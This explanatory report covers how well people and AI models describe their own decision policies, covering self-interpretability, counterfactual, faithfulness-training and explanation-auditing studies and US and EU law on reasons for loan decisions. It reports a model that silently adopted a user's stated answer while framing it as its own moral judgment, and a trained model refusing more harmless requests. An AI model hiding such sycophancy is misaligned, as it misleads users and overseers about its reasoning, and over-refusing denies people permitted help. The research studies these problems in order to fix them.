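These correlations are higher than specialists expected. The average prediction of 147 decision scientists was 0.44 for the homes, and none predicted more than 0.80. The participants also knew something that their choices did not reveal to an observer. About half of those choosing homes used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still high without these participants (0.75 and 0.82).

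People were less accurate in describing their decision method. They did better than the one-in-six accuracy expected from guessing, but more than half in every study described their method wrongly. This matters for predicting their decisions because, as the lending example shows, correct weights can accompany a wrong account of how the facts combine.

Nisbett and Wilson's claim now looks too broad, at least for deliberate choices that involve a few listed features. But the conditions favoured accurate reports, because the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose and asked them soon afterwards. Individuals' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and no trait that the researchers measured, including how insightful participants thought they were, reliably predicted who would be accurate. A loan officer's confidence in her account of her own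 policy is therefore little evidence that the account is right.

### Models that report weights they have learned

Researchers can train a policy into an AI model and then ask the model about it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as "Macbeth", who was shopping for a flat. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 on five features, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character without ever showing the models the weights.

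The models learned to choose roughly as the characters would. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them to imagine making such a choice and to report only the weights. The table shows how well the reported weights matched the weights fitted to the models' actual choices.

| Who reports the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
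| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model with the new preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models failed, so common sense was almost no help, and the trained models must have learned something about their own new preferences. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. But these characters' preferences came from the models' general knowledge, so common sense could have helped with these reports too.

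Plunkett and colleagues note that the models' best correlations are similar to those for people. The comparison is loose because the human figures average a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figures pool the weights of all the characters. They also leave open whether the models introspect. The models may simply have learned to describe Macbeth correctly by learning to choose like him. That distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the weights, as long as the description stays accurate. It would matter if later training changed the choices but not the description.

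### Asking a model what would reverse its decision

A model could describe roughly which factors affect its decisions and still be unable to identify where those decisions change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for *self-generated counterfactuals*, which are changes to a case that would have reversed the model's own decision. One task was to predict from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The others were to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease.

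The researchers limited each task to between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases so that they could give the model every one and learn exactly where its decision changed. They tested each counterfactual in a new conversation and scored whether it was *valid*, meaning that the model reversed its decision, and *minimal*, meaning that no smaller change would have reversed it. They measured the size of a change by expressing the shift in each fact as a share of that fact's full range, then averaging across all the facts.

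When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it usually changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always gave valid counterfactuals, but on the house prices they overshot the nearest valid one by an average of 42 per cent of the maximum possible distance. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time.

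The models were then asked for the smallest change that would work, and this time they usually changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all models and tasks, only 15 per cent of answers gave the smallest valid change, up from 3 per cent with the simpler request.

The agent could fail the approved loan applicant in both ways. "We would have refused you if you had no income, a past default, existing debt and no guarantor" is true but tells her almost nothing about what the decision depends on. "We would have refused you if you had existing debt" names a small change but is false. The useful answer is "We would have refused you if you had no income." Günther and colleagues showed that a counterfactual tells the listener about a whole region of cases if she knows it is the nearest one, but the models could not give her that assurance.

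Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's reasoning and found no attempt to predict the model's own decisions. The reasoning was about the boundary of some other, unknown model. Telling the model to predict its own decisions raised validity only from 21 to 23 per cent. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle, since o3 compared distances correctly in all 1,000 trials. Inconsistency wasn't either, at least for Llama 3.3 on the income task, where 91 per cent of the failed counterfactuals still failed under all fifty rewordings of the question.

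The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But the tasks were about as easy as such tasks can be, with at most four facts. Observers predict a model slightly better from its own explanations than from another model's. That finding is compatible with these results, because a model can describe its general tendencies without knowing the exact point at which its decision changes. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models fail because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

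### Rewarding reasoning that makes a model predictable

*Counterfactual Simulation Training*, from Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, supplies such a reward. It applies to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and one round works as follows:

1. The researchers write two versions of a question. In the main experiments, one version contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer.
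2. The model answers both versions.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning for the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to say openly what influenced it, with up to ten attempts to get the simulator to predict correctly.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

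In one example, a woman asked whether it was morally unacceptable to have eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving, and added that she thought the answer was no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "no", although it answered "yes" without her remark. Before training, the model presented "no" as a moral judgment in its reasoning. After training, it still answered "no", but in its reasoning it gave the case for "yes" and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

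On a set of logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Training worked much better than instructing a model to reason faithfully, and the improvement carried over to cues not used in training.

Training improved reports about cues in favour of an answer, but hardly improved reports about cues against one, such as a fake note marking an option as incorrect. The score that balances detections against false alarms rose from 34 to 72 per cent for cues in favour of an answer, and from 53 to 57 per cent for cues against one.

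Hase and Potts also used more varied pairs of questions, such as pairs in which "least" replaced "most". The simulator's accuracy on these improved by only about 2 percentage points, and on two of the four datasets that gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to guess rather than from better reasoning. Learning to report cues did not help with these questions.

So the method seems good at teaching a model to admit to one known kind of but-for cause. When the model admits that the professor's opinion influenced its answer, the reader learns what it would have answered without that opinion. She then knows the model's answer in one more case, but still not how it decides when nobody has inserted a cue.

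### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

*Self-CTRL*, which Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, introduced, works on statements about whole classes of cases. A model describes how it handles a certain kind of request. Separately, it responds to a request of that kind. A score φ measures how well the description predicts the response, and training can raise φ in either of two ways. *Explanation training* changes the descriptions to fit the behaviour, while *behaviour training* changes the behaviour to fit the descriptions. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture:

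loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss.

The simplest test used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. A model learned to produce realistic sequences of tosses for every coin, but learned to state the probability of heads for only fifty. Explanation training on forty of the others rewarded it for naming a probability that fitted its own tosses. For the last ten coins, which this training never used, the match between stated and actual probabilities rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than naming the average for every coin. Teaching a model the true probabilities of the other ninety coins gave almost the same R², 0.62.

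In the second test, which concerned harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B stated rules about what it would refuse, and a panel of AI judges scored whether its responses followed them. In the table, "Gain" is the normalized simulatability gain from the previous section, measured on 400 borderline requests. "Refusals as stated" is the share the model refused of the requests its rule implied it would refuse. The last column is the success rate of harmful requests in a standard safety test.

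| Training | Gain | Refusals as stated | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 15.0% |
| Explanations only (λ = 0) | 0.81 | 92% | somewhat fewer |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only (λ = 1) | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

Behaviour training made the model much safer, but an outsider trying to predict its behaviour now did worse with its rules than without them. The rules had stayed vague, so the judges in training and the outside observer could read them differently. The model also refused 10 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. That would annoy many users, though Pres and colleagues call the shift small.

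A model's report can easily match its behaviour without being useful. For example, a model that reports refusing everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. In early attempts, models often drifted towards reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which fits almost any behaviour. The researchers therefore required each rule to specify what the model would refuse, what it would do and under what conditions. They also chose judges with conflicting ethical views, who would disagree about a vague rule.

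Even with these measures, the method can only teach a model about behaviour that appears in training. A second model, Qwen3-8B, complied with so many requests that there were hardly any refusals for its rules to describe. Pres and colleagues did not test requests designed to trick the model, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviour.

### Correcting the report or changing the policy

Suppose the bank finds that readers take "because you have a steady income" to be its agent's whole rule. The bank could add words that rule out this reading without changing any of the agent's decisions.

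The bank could instead change the agent so that it decides by income alone. This would reverse the five decisions that those readers now get wrong. The one-line explanation would then be complete, but some applicants who now qualify through a guarantor would lose their loans to keep it short.

Only the corrected report helps someone asking about a past decision. If the agent refused her last month, a policy the bank adopts today cannot explain why. A corrected report can also expose a bad policy. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The rule is silly, but an accurate statement of it lets an inspector see the problem and ask for a change.

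Changing the policy to match the stated rule is more useful to someone who has to rely on that rule from now on, provided the rule is clear and worth following. The explanation then becomes closer to a promise. When the existing policy is too complicated to state, changing it may also be the only way to make a short explanation complete. However, the agent may give up something it did well, and Pres and colleagues accept that their method could discourage strategies that work but are hard to put into words.

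## What several answers and policy summaries add

When a policy is too long to state and the bank doesn't want to change it, people can still ask several questions about it. Each new answer can settle more cases, but the obvious questions aren't always the most useful.

### Three questions that settle the lending policy

Suppose the approved applicant has heard the fuller answer: an income and a clean record are enough for approval, and she needed both. If she assumes that favourable facts never hurt an applicant's chances, fourteen policies are still possible, and the answers to three "what if" questions reduce them to one.

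| What would the agent do with someone who has... | Decision | Policies still possible |
|---|---|---|
| (before any question) | – | 14 |
| no income, a past default, a guarantor and no debt? | approve | 5 |
| an income, a past default, a guarantor and debt? | refuse | 2 |
| no income, no past default, a guarantor and debt? | refuse | 1 |

The first answer reveals the guarantor route. It rules out so many policies because it concerns the weakest possible applicant with a guarantor and no debt. If the agent approves him, it must approve everyone else with a guarantor and no debt. Asking about someone who also had a clean record would have revealed the route too, but would have left eleven policies possible. The other two answers show that applicants with debt can't use this route.

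The applicant would learn nothing by changing one fact at a time, which is probably how many people would start. She can already work out what would have happened if she had debt, a guarantor, no income or a past default, so she would still have fourteen policies to choose from. Asking about a guarantor doesn't help her because the agent would approve her anyway. Her neighbour, whom the agent refused because of his past default, could discover the route at once by asking the same question. A question about one extra advantage is informative only if the agent would refuse the person without it.

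A listener who thinks any policy is possible would need to ask ten questions, one for each case the fuller answer leaves open, but a listener who is certain that the rule is a plain list of required facts would see no reason to ask any.

### Do people benefit from follow-up questions?

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) tested whether conversation helps people understand explanations of image classifiers. Participants saw three classifiers give the same answers for five images, with highlights showing which parts of each image had influenced the answer. They had to choose which classifier would be most accurate on new images. One group then discussed an explanation with what they believed was a chatbot, but a human expert was answering their questions. The other group spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, rereading the explanation.

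When LIME produced the highlighting, conversation raised the share of correct choices from 38 to 53 per cent, while rereading raised it only from 37 to 40 per cent. With Grad-CAM, a more intuitive method, conversation raised the share from 82 to 92 per cent and rereading made little difference. So the answers helped, not just the extra time. But the researchers had picked images on which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations, and a chatbot might not answer as well as their experts.

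A study of loan decisions was less encouraging. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also ask which facts had mattered most, what small change would reverse the prediction, or what the AI would predict for an altered applicant. Some did this through a dashboard and others through a chat.

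The groups' average accuracy ranged from 62 to 67 per cent, with no significant differences, but people who could ask questions followed the AI more often, even when it was wrong. When the AI disagreed with people who had been right at first, those who saw only its advice kept their answer 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 29 per cent for those with the dashboard and 11 per cent when a language model ran the chat. The language-model group also scored worst on an objective measure of how well they understood the role of the applicants' features. He and colleagues suspect that the interfaces gave people an illusion of understanding. People who can ask "what if" evidently don't always ask the questions that would expose a mistake.

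### Auditing many explanations together

One applicant can ask only a limited number of questions, but thousands of customers could pool the explanations they receive and check them against one another. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many explanations they would need.

In their setting, an explanation of case x has two parts: a region R_x of cases around x, and a simple model g_x that is supposed to match the agent's decisions f inside that region. For "a steady income and a clean record are enough", the region is everyone with both, and the simple model is "approve". The explanation's error is

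local loss at x = Pr( g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R_x ).

The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, such as 5 per cent, and wants to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. The auditor receives n cases drawn at random from the population, with the agent's decision and explanation for each, but can't choose the cases or look inside the agent.

To test an explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall inside its region. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that every auditing method will often fail for some agents and explanations unless the number of cases, n, is roughly proportional to 1/λ. They also describe a method that succeeds with about that many cases. If every region shrinks to half its size, the auditor therefore needs about twice as many cases.

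The fuller answer about the loan is easy to audit. If all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, a quarter of them have an income and a clean record, so among a hundred customers' letters there would be about 25 we could use to check it. A rule that cited twenty independent yes/no facts, each true of half the population, would be much harder to audit because it would apply to fewer than one customer in a million.

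With numerical features, the regions can shrink just as fast. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which all the cases lie on three nested spheres in a space with d features. The model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. If a linear model explains a case on the outer sphere and applies within a ball around it, the explanation either errs on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. That limit is 1 in 27 with four features and less than one in a billion with twenty. The ball has to be tiny because a flat boundary can approximate a curved sphere only over a small area.

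This example is artificial, and the paper acknowledges that anchors for tables with few features can be large enough to audit. It predicts that the problem will be common with images, where an explanation may apply to almost no natural image except the one it was produced for. The paper concludes that groups of users can never guarantee that a model's explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

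Being able to submit invented applications would already help an inspector a great deal, because there would be no need to wait for real customers who fit a rule, however few there were. *XAudit* (2022) studies auditors who query a model and receive explanations along with its answers. In its experiments, every type of explanation substantially reduced the average number of queries, though some gave little help in the worst case. However, its results assume that the explanations are correct, which is what a distrustful customer wants to check. Passing an audit isn't enough for trust either, because every explanation could match the agent's decisions in its region and still be misleading in some other way.

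### When one action depends on the next

The lending agent makes one decision per applicant, but a chess program that gives up its queen does so because of what it predicts will happen several moves later. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that methods designed for single decisions can show which inputs influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term goal or how the agent plans to deal with the consequences.

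Suppose the bank's agent could also offer a small trial loan. "Because you have a steady income" might be a true explanation of the offer. But the applicant would also need to know that the trial tests whether she repays, and what the agent will do if she pays late. A fuller answer would describe a plan with branches: a larger loan if she pays on time, and perhaps a second trial if she doesn't.

Describing the whole plan is difficult too. Baier and colleagues note that a plan can have hundreds or thousands of steps. An agent may also change its plan midway or meet events that its model of the world left out, and an explanation of the original plan then no longer covers what the agent does.

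### Showing the agent in selected situations

A *policy summary* conveys an agent's behaviour by showing what it does in a small selection of situations, often as short video clips. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes summaries made of sequences of actions, summaries made of critical moments, and summaries that compare two policies. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward.)

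One widely used method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks the moments at which the choice of action matters most. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s. In its original form, the method scores the importance of a situation as

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a).

For a self-driving car, an empty road would get a low score because most actions lead to similar results, while a pedestrian stepping out would get a high score because braking and accelerating have very different consequences. The method keeps the highest-scoring situations and adds the moments just before and after each one. A later version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also avoids showing several situations that look alike.

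In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested such summaries with 133 people. They trained three agents to play the video game Pacman, in which the player eats pills in a maze and avoids ghosts. One received the normal rewards, one received rewards only for eating "power pills", and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Since the game has nine actions, some of which overlap, the researchers measured importance by the gap between the best and second-best actions.

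Each summary showed five situations, with the ten moments before and after each. Some participants saw situations that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had picked as important, while others saw situations chosen at random. Half the summaries also had *saliency maps*, which highlighted in green the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's action. A saliency map is a local explanation, so the experiment compared the benefit of adding local information with the benefit of choosing better situations.

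Participants first picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them, earning a bonus when they chose the better player.

| What participants saw | Score for picking objects | Better player chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 1.50 | 54% |
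| Random situations with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important situations | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important situations with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

People who watched random situations without maps chose the better player barely more often than chance. Showing important situations instead of random ones clearly improved the object scores, with or without maps. It also improved the choice of player, though significantly only in the groups without maps. Saliency maps had no statistically significant effects, but they may have helped people who saw important situations describe the strategies in their own words, since the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088).

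The summaries and maps seem to help with different questions. The summaries helped people identify an agent's goals, such as eating power pills, while the maps helped them notice that the agents mostly attended to the area around Pacman. But most participants didn't mention the maps when justifying their answers, and some found them hard to interpret. Huber and colleagues also point out that anyone testing local explanations has to choose which situations to explain, and that this choice may strongly affect the results.

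Summaries can also describe agents that work as a team. In a small study from *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people correctly answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions using a new kind of summary designed for teams and 3.1 using an existing kind.

### Describing a policy by its differences from another

A bank that replaces its lending agent could tell staff that the new one "does the same as the old one, but also approves people with a guarantor and no debt". That description conveys the whole policy to anyone who knows that the old agent approved people with an income and no past default. Like the answer to a contrastive question, it is short because it leaves out what the two agents have in common.

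*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether such descriptions make a policy easier to use. Participants memorised how a player called Alice moves through a maze. She moves up in one half and down in the other, and stays still if something is in the way. Participants then predicted another player's moves from a decision tree. A complete tree gave an action for every position, while a contrastive tree gave an action only where the player differed from Alice and marked all other positions "same as Alice". Small trees had four or five end points and large ones had nine or ten.

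| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Right with complete | Right with contrastive | Faster predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | 86% | 80% | no significant difference |
| small | large | 83% | 72% | complete |
| large | small | 84% | 92% | no significant difference |
| large | large | 90% | 80% | complete |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The complete trees were never significantly slower to use, even when they were about twice the size of the contrastive ones. People also found small complete trees easier than contrastive trees of either size. Having to recall Alice's move may have cancelled out the advantage of a shorter description. Recall might be easier for bank staff who had worked with the old agent for years, and contrastive descriptions might do better if the complete ones were too large to fit on a screen.

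The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so those who remained were probably better than average at reading such trees. They still predicted between 10 and 17 per cent of the moves wrongly with the complete policy in front of them, which shows that readers can make mistakes with a description that covers every case.

### Letting someone else choose the situations

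The designer of a summary usually decides which situations it shows. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users choose instead. It searches recordings of an agent for clips that match a user's request, such as those where a car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4. Users pick the start, the end and a condition from menus, which allow 30,000 requests in the driving version.

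In pilot studies, people wrote requests in their own words, but many were too vague to search for, such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log". With the menus, people with no training in logic matched requests to clips or descriptions about 90 per cent of the time on four of six test questions. In a second study, participants with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults with this system than with a HIGHLIGHTS summary. They could form a suspicion, look for clips that would confirm or refute it, and then ask for more.

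But the system can show only what the agent has already done. Users wanted to see the agent react to emergency vehicles and obstacles on the road, which they couldn't request through the menus. Even a better menu wouldn't help if such a situation never came up in the recordings.

AXIS, a system that Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, introduced, creates new situations in a simulator. A user asks why a vehicle did something, and a language model then investigates in up to ten rounds:

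1. The model chooses an experiment. It can add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently from a certain time, or look up what one was doing.
2. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the result as text.
3. The model drafts an explanation from the results so far, then either chooses another experiment or stops.

After the last round, the model writes a final answer based on all the experiments.

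In one scene, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. When the model removes vehicle 1 from the simulation, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. When it makes vehicle 0 stay behind vehicle 1, the journey becomes slower and less safe. The model correctly concludes that vehicle 0 changed lanes to avoid being held up. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly explained the lane change by saying that vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space".

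Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenes with five language models from 2024 and 2025. Another model, Claude 3.5, took the place of human readers. It rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5, then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. Each cell shows the score without the simulator, then with AXIS.

| Model | Correctness | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
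|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

AXIS made the explanations more correct for every model, but predictions of the next action got worse for three of the five. With no explanation, Claude predicted 56 per cent of the goals and 53 per cent of the actions. The comparison favours AXIS because it uses the highest-rated explanation from any round, which was not always the final answer.

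In two scenes, another driver behaved irrationally, and the models mostly missed this. They seemed to assume that everyone follows the rules of the road, so they never ran an experiment in which someone broke them. The listener who is sure the lending rule is a plain list makes a similar mistake by never asking about guarantors. Newer models might design better experiments, but their answers would still be only as good as the simulation of how drivers behave.

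### The situations a summary leaves out

A policy summary covers more of the policy than an explanation of one decision, but it is still a partial explanation. How much it leaves open depends heavily on which cases it includes. For someone who assumes that favourable facts never hurt, six examples are enough to convey the lending agent's entire policy:

- The agent approves someone with an income, no past default, debt and no guarantor.
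- It approves someone with no income, a past default, no debt and a guarantor.
- It refuses four people who each have just one of the first two advantages (an income or a clean record) and just one of the other two (a guarantor or no debt).

A summary of all eight cases without a guarantor would be longer but would leave fourteen policies possible. The bank could easily produce such a summary by accident if it sampled its recent decisions and few applicants had guarantors.

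Choosing important situations partly remedies this because it can include rare cases that a random sample would miss. But HIGHLIGHTS measures importance using the agent's own reward estimates. If a driving agent fails to detect a danger, its estimates may be about equal for every action, and the summary will probably omit the situation an inspector would most want to see. A selection of dramatic moments can also give viewers a false idea of what the agent usually does.

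A summary therefore needs the same kind of check as a printed reason. Its makers should say where the situations came from and how they chose them, then test whether viewers can predict what the agent does in a separate sample of situations from the population that matters. People who had studied only the eight cases without a guarantor would probably overlook the guarantor route, and this test would reveal that.

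## What the law accepts as an adequate statement of reasons

US credit law and EU data protection law both require a bank to give reasons for individual decisions, and regulators and judges have had to decide how much the bank must disclose. Neither law requires the bank to show that its explanations help people predict what its agent will do.

The approved applicant's neighbour is a good test of their answers. He has a steady income, no debt, a past default and no guarantor. He can't undo the default, but he could get the loan by finding a guarantor.

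### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, written by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out what lenders must do to comply. Under the regulation's notice rule, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that he has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant fell short of its passing score.

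A lender does not have to give reasons for an approval, and can announce it by paying out the money. The approved applicant's line about her income is therefore more than the regulation requires.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must name the factors it actually used, even if the applicant can't see why a factor, such as the age of his car, is relevant. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against him, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

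Some lenders add up points for each factor, and the commentary allows them several ways to choose the principal reasons, including picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. The lending agent doesn't use points, but suppose the bank gives one point for each favourable fact to choose its reasons. The table assumes that most applicants have an income and a clean record, and that few have a guarantor.

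| Favourable fact | Average points, all applicants | Neighbour's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.9 | 1 | none |
| No existing debt | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| No past default | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Guarantor | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

His default accounts for by far the largest shortfall. Apart from addresses and a standard paragraph about discrimination, the bank's notice could therefore read:

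> We have refused your application. The principal reason is your past default on a loan.

This is true, but the neighbour will probably conclude that the default permanently disqualifies him. If he also concludes that the agent approves everyone without a default, he will be wrong about five of the sixteen possible cases. The method misses the guarantor because it compares the neighbour with other applicants rather than considering how his own application could have been different. The rarer guarantors are, the less likely a notice is to mention them.

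The commentary requires lenders to state every principal reason, and he could object that his lack of a guarantor was one too. But the regulation doesn't define "principal", so it's unclear whether he would win.

Listing more reasons can mislead the applicant in a different way. A complete notice to the woman with an income and a guarantor would cite both her existing debt and her past default, so the bank couldn't pick whichever reason suited it. But she might think she had to deal with both problems, even though paying off the debt would be enough.

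### Withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

Some lenders use models so complex that the lenders struggle to identify the reasons for a refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that complexity does not excuse lenders from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that they may not use a model that prevents them from doing so. In another circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to tick the nearest item on its sample forms' checklist of reasons if that item didn't accurately describe the real reason.

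Neither circular is still in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Krieg DeVault says the agency's general grounds were that guidance that goes beyond the law is unlawful, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it reduces the burden of compliance.

The withdrawal did not change the regulation or its commentary, which still require the actual reasons. So a bank that can't work out why its model refused someone still seems to be breaking the law. Under the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, proper use of a sample form satisfies the duty to give reasons, but ticking a false reason is hardly proper use. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), from the law firm Venable, warns that state regulators, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents.

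Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027, when banks there must show customers all the data that an AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The neighbour would then see all four facts, but not how they combine.

### The logic of an automated decision in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a system makes about someone without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. The person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

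A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data, yet the score it sent her showed very good credit. The lending agent's four facts also have equal weight on average, but knowing this wouldn't help the neighbour understand why he was refused.

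The agency itself had not refused the contract. But in an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it to accept or reject a customer (Mondaq, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

A court in Vienna then had to decide what the agency still had to disclose to CK. The court's expert thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the formula assigned to each item, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

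The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. She should be able to understand which of her data the system had used, however complex it was. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but left that to the court in Vienna. The agency would also have to explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one behind the refusal.

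If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

For the neighbour, the bank might follow the judges' suggestion and write:

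> A computer program refused your application. It used four facts: you have a steady income, no existing debt, a past default and no guarantor. It would have approved you if you had no past default, or if you had a guarantor. Having existing debt or no income would not have changed the result.

This notice is much more useful than the US one because it reveals the guarantor route. But its last sentence could lead him to think that debt doesn't matter. He might borrow elsewhere and then come back with a guarantor, and the agent would refuse him again. Every statement in the notice is true of a single change, but none covers two changes at once, and together they settle only five of the sixteen cases.

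The bank could avoid this by adding that a guarantor helps him only while he has no debt. It could also print the whole rule, which is short enough to count as concise and intelligible. It is less clear whether the bank must print the whole rule, because the right concerns how the agent used his data to reach his result.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions in which an AI system played a part, even if a person made the final choice. People affected can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

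The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including assessing people's creditworthiness, but not safety systems for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supplies. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone refused by a system without human involvement would normally rely on the GDPR.

Article 86 and the rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the later date covers systems that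 control access to essential services.

The amendment did not change Article 86. Provisions it left unchanged began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the right Article 86 grants formally exists in December 2026. But that right depends on a high-risk classification that does not yet apply, so it probably has no practical effect until 2 December 2027. Even after that date, the Act will not apply to most systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly.

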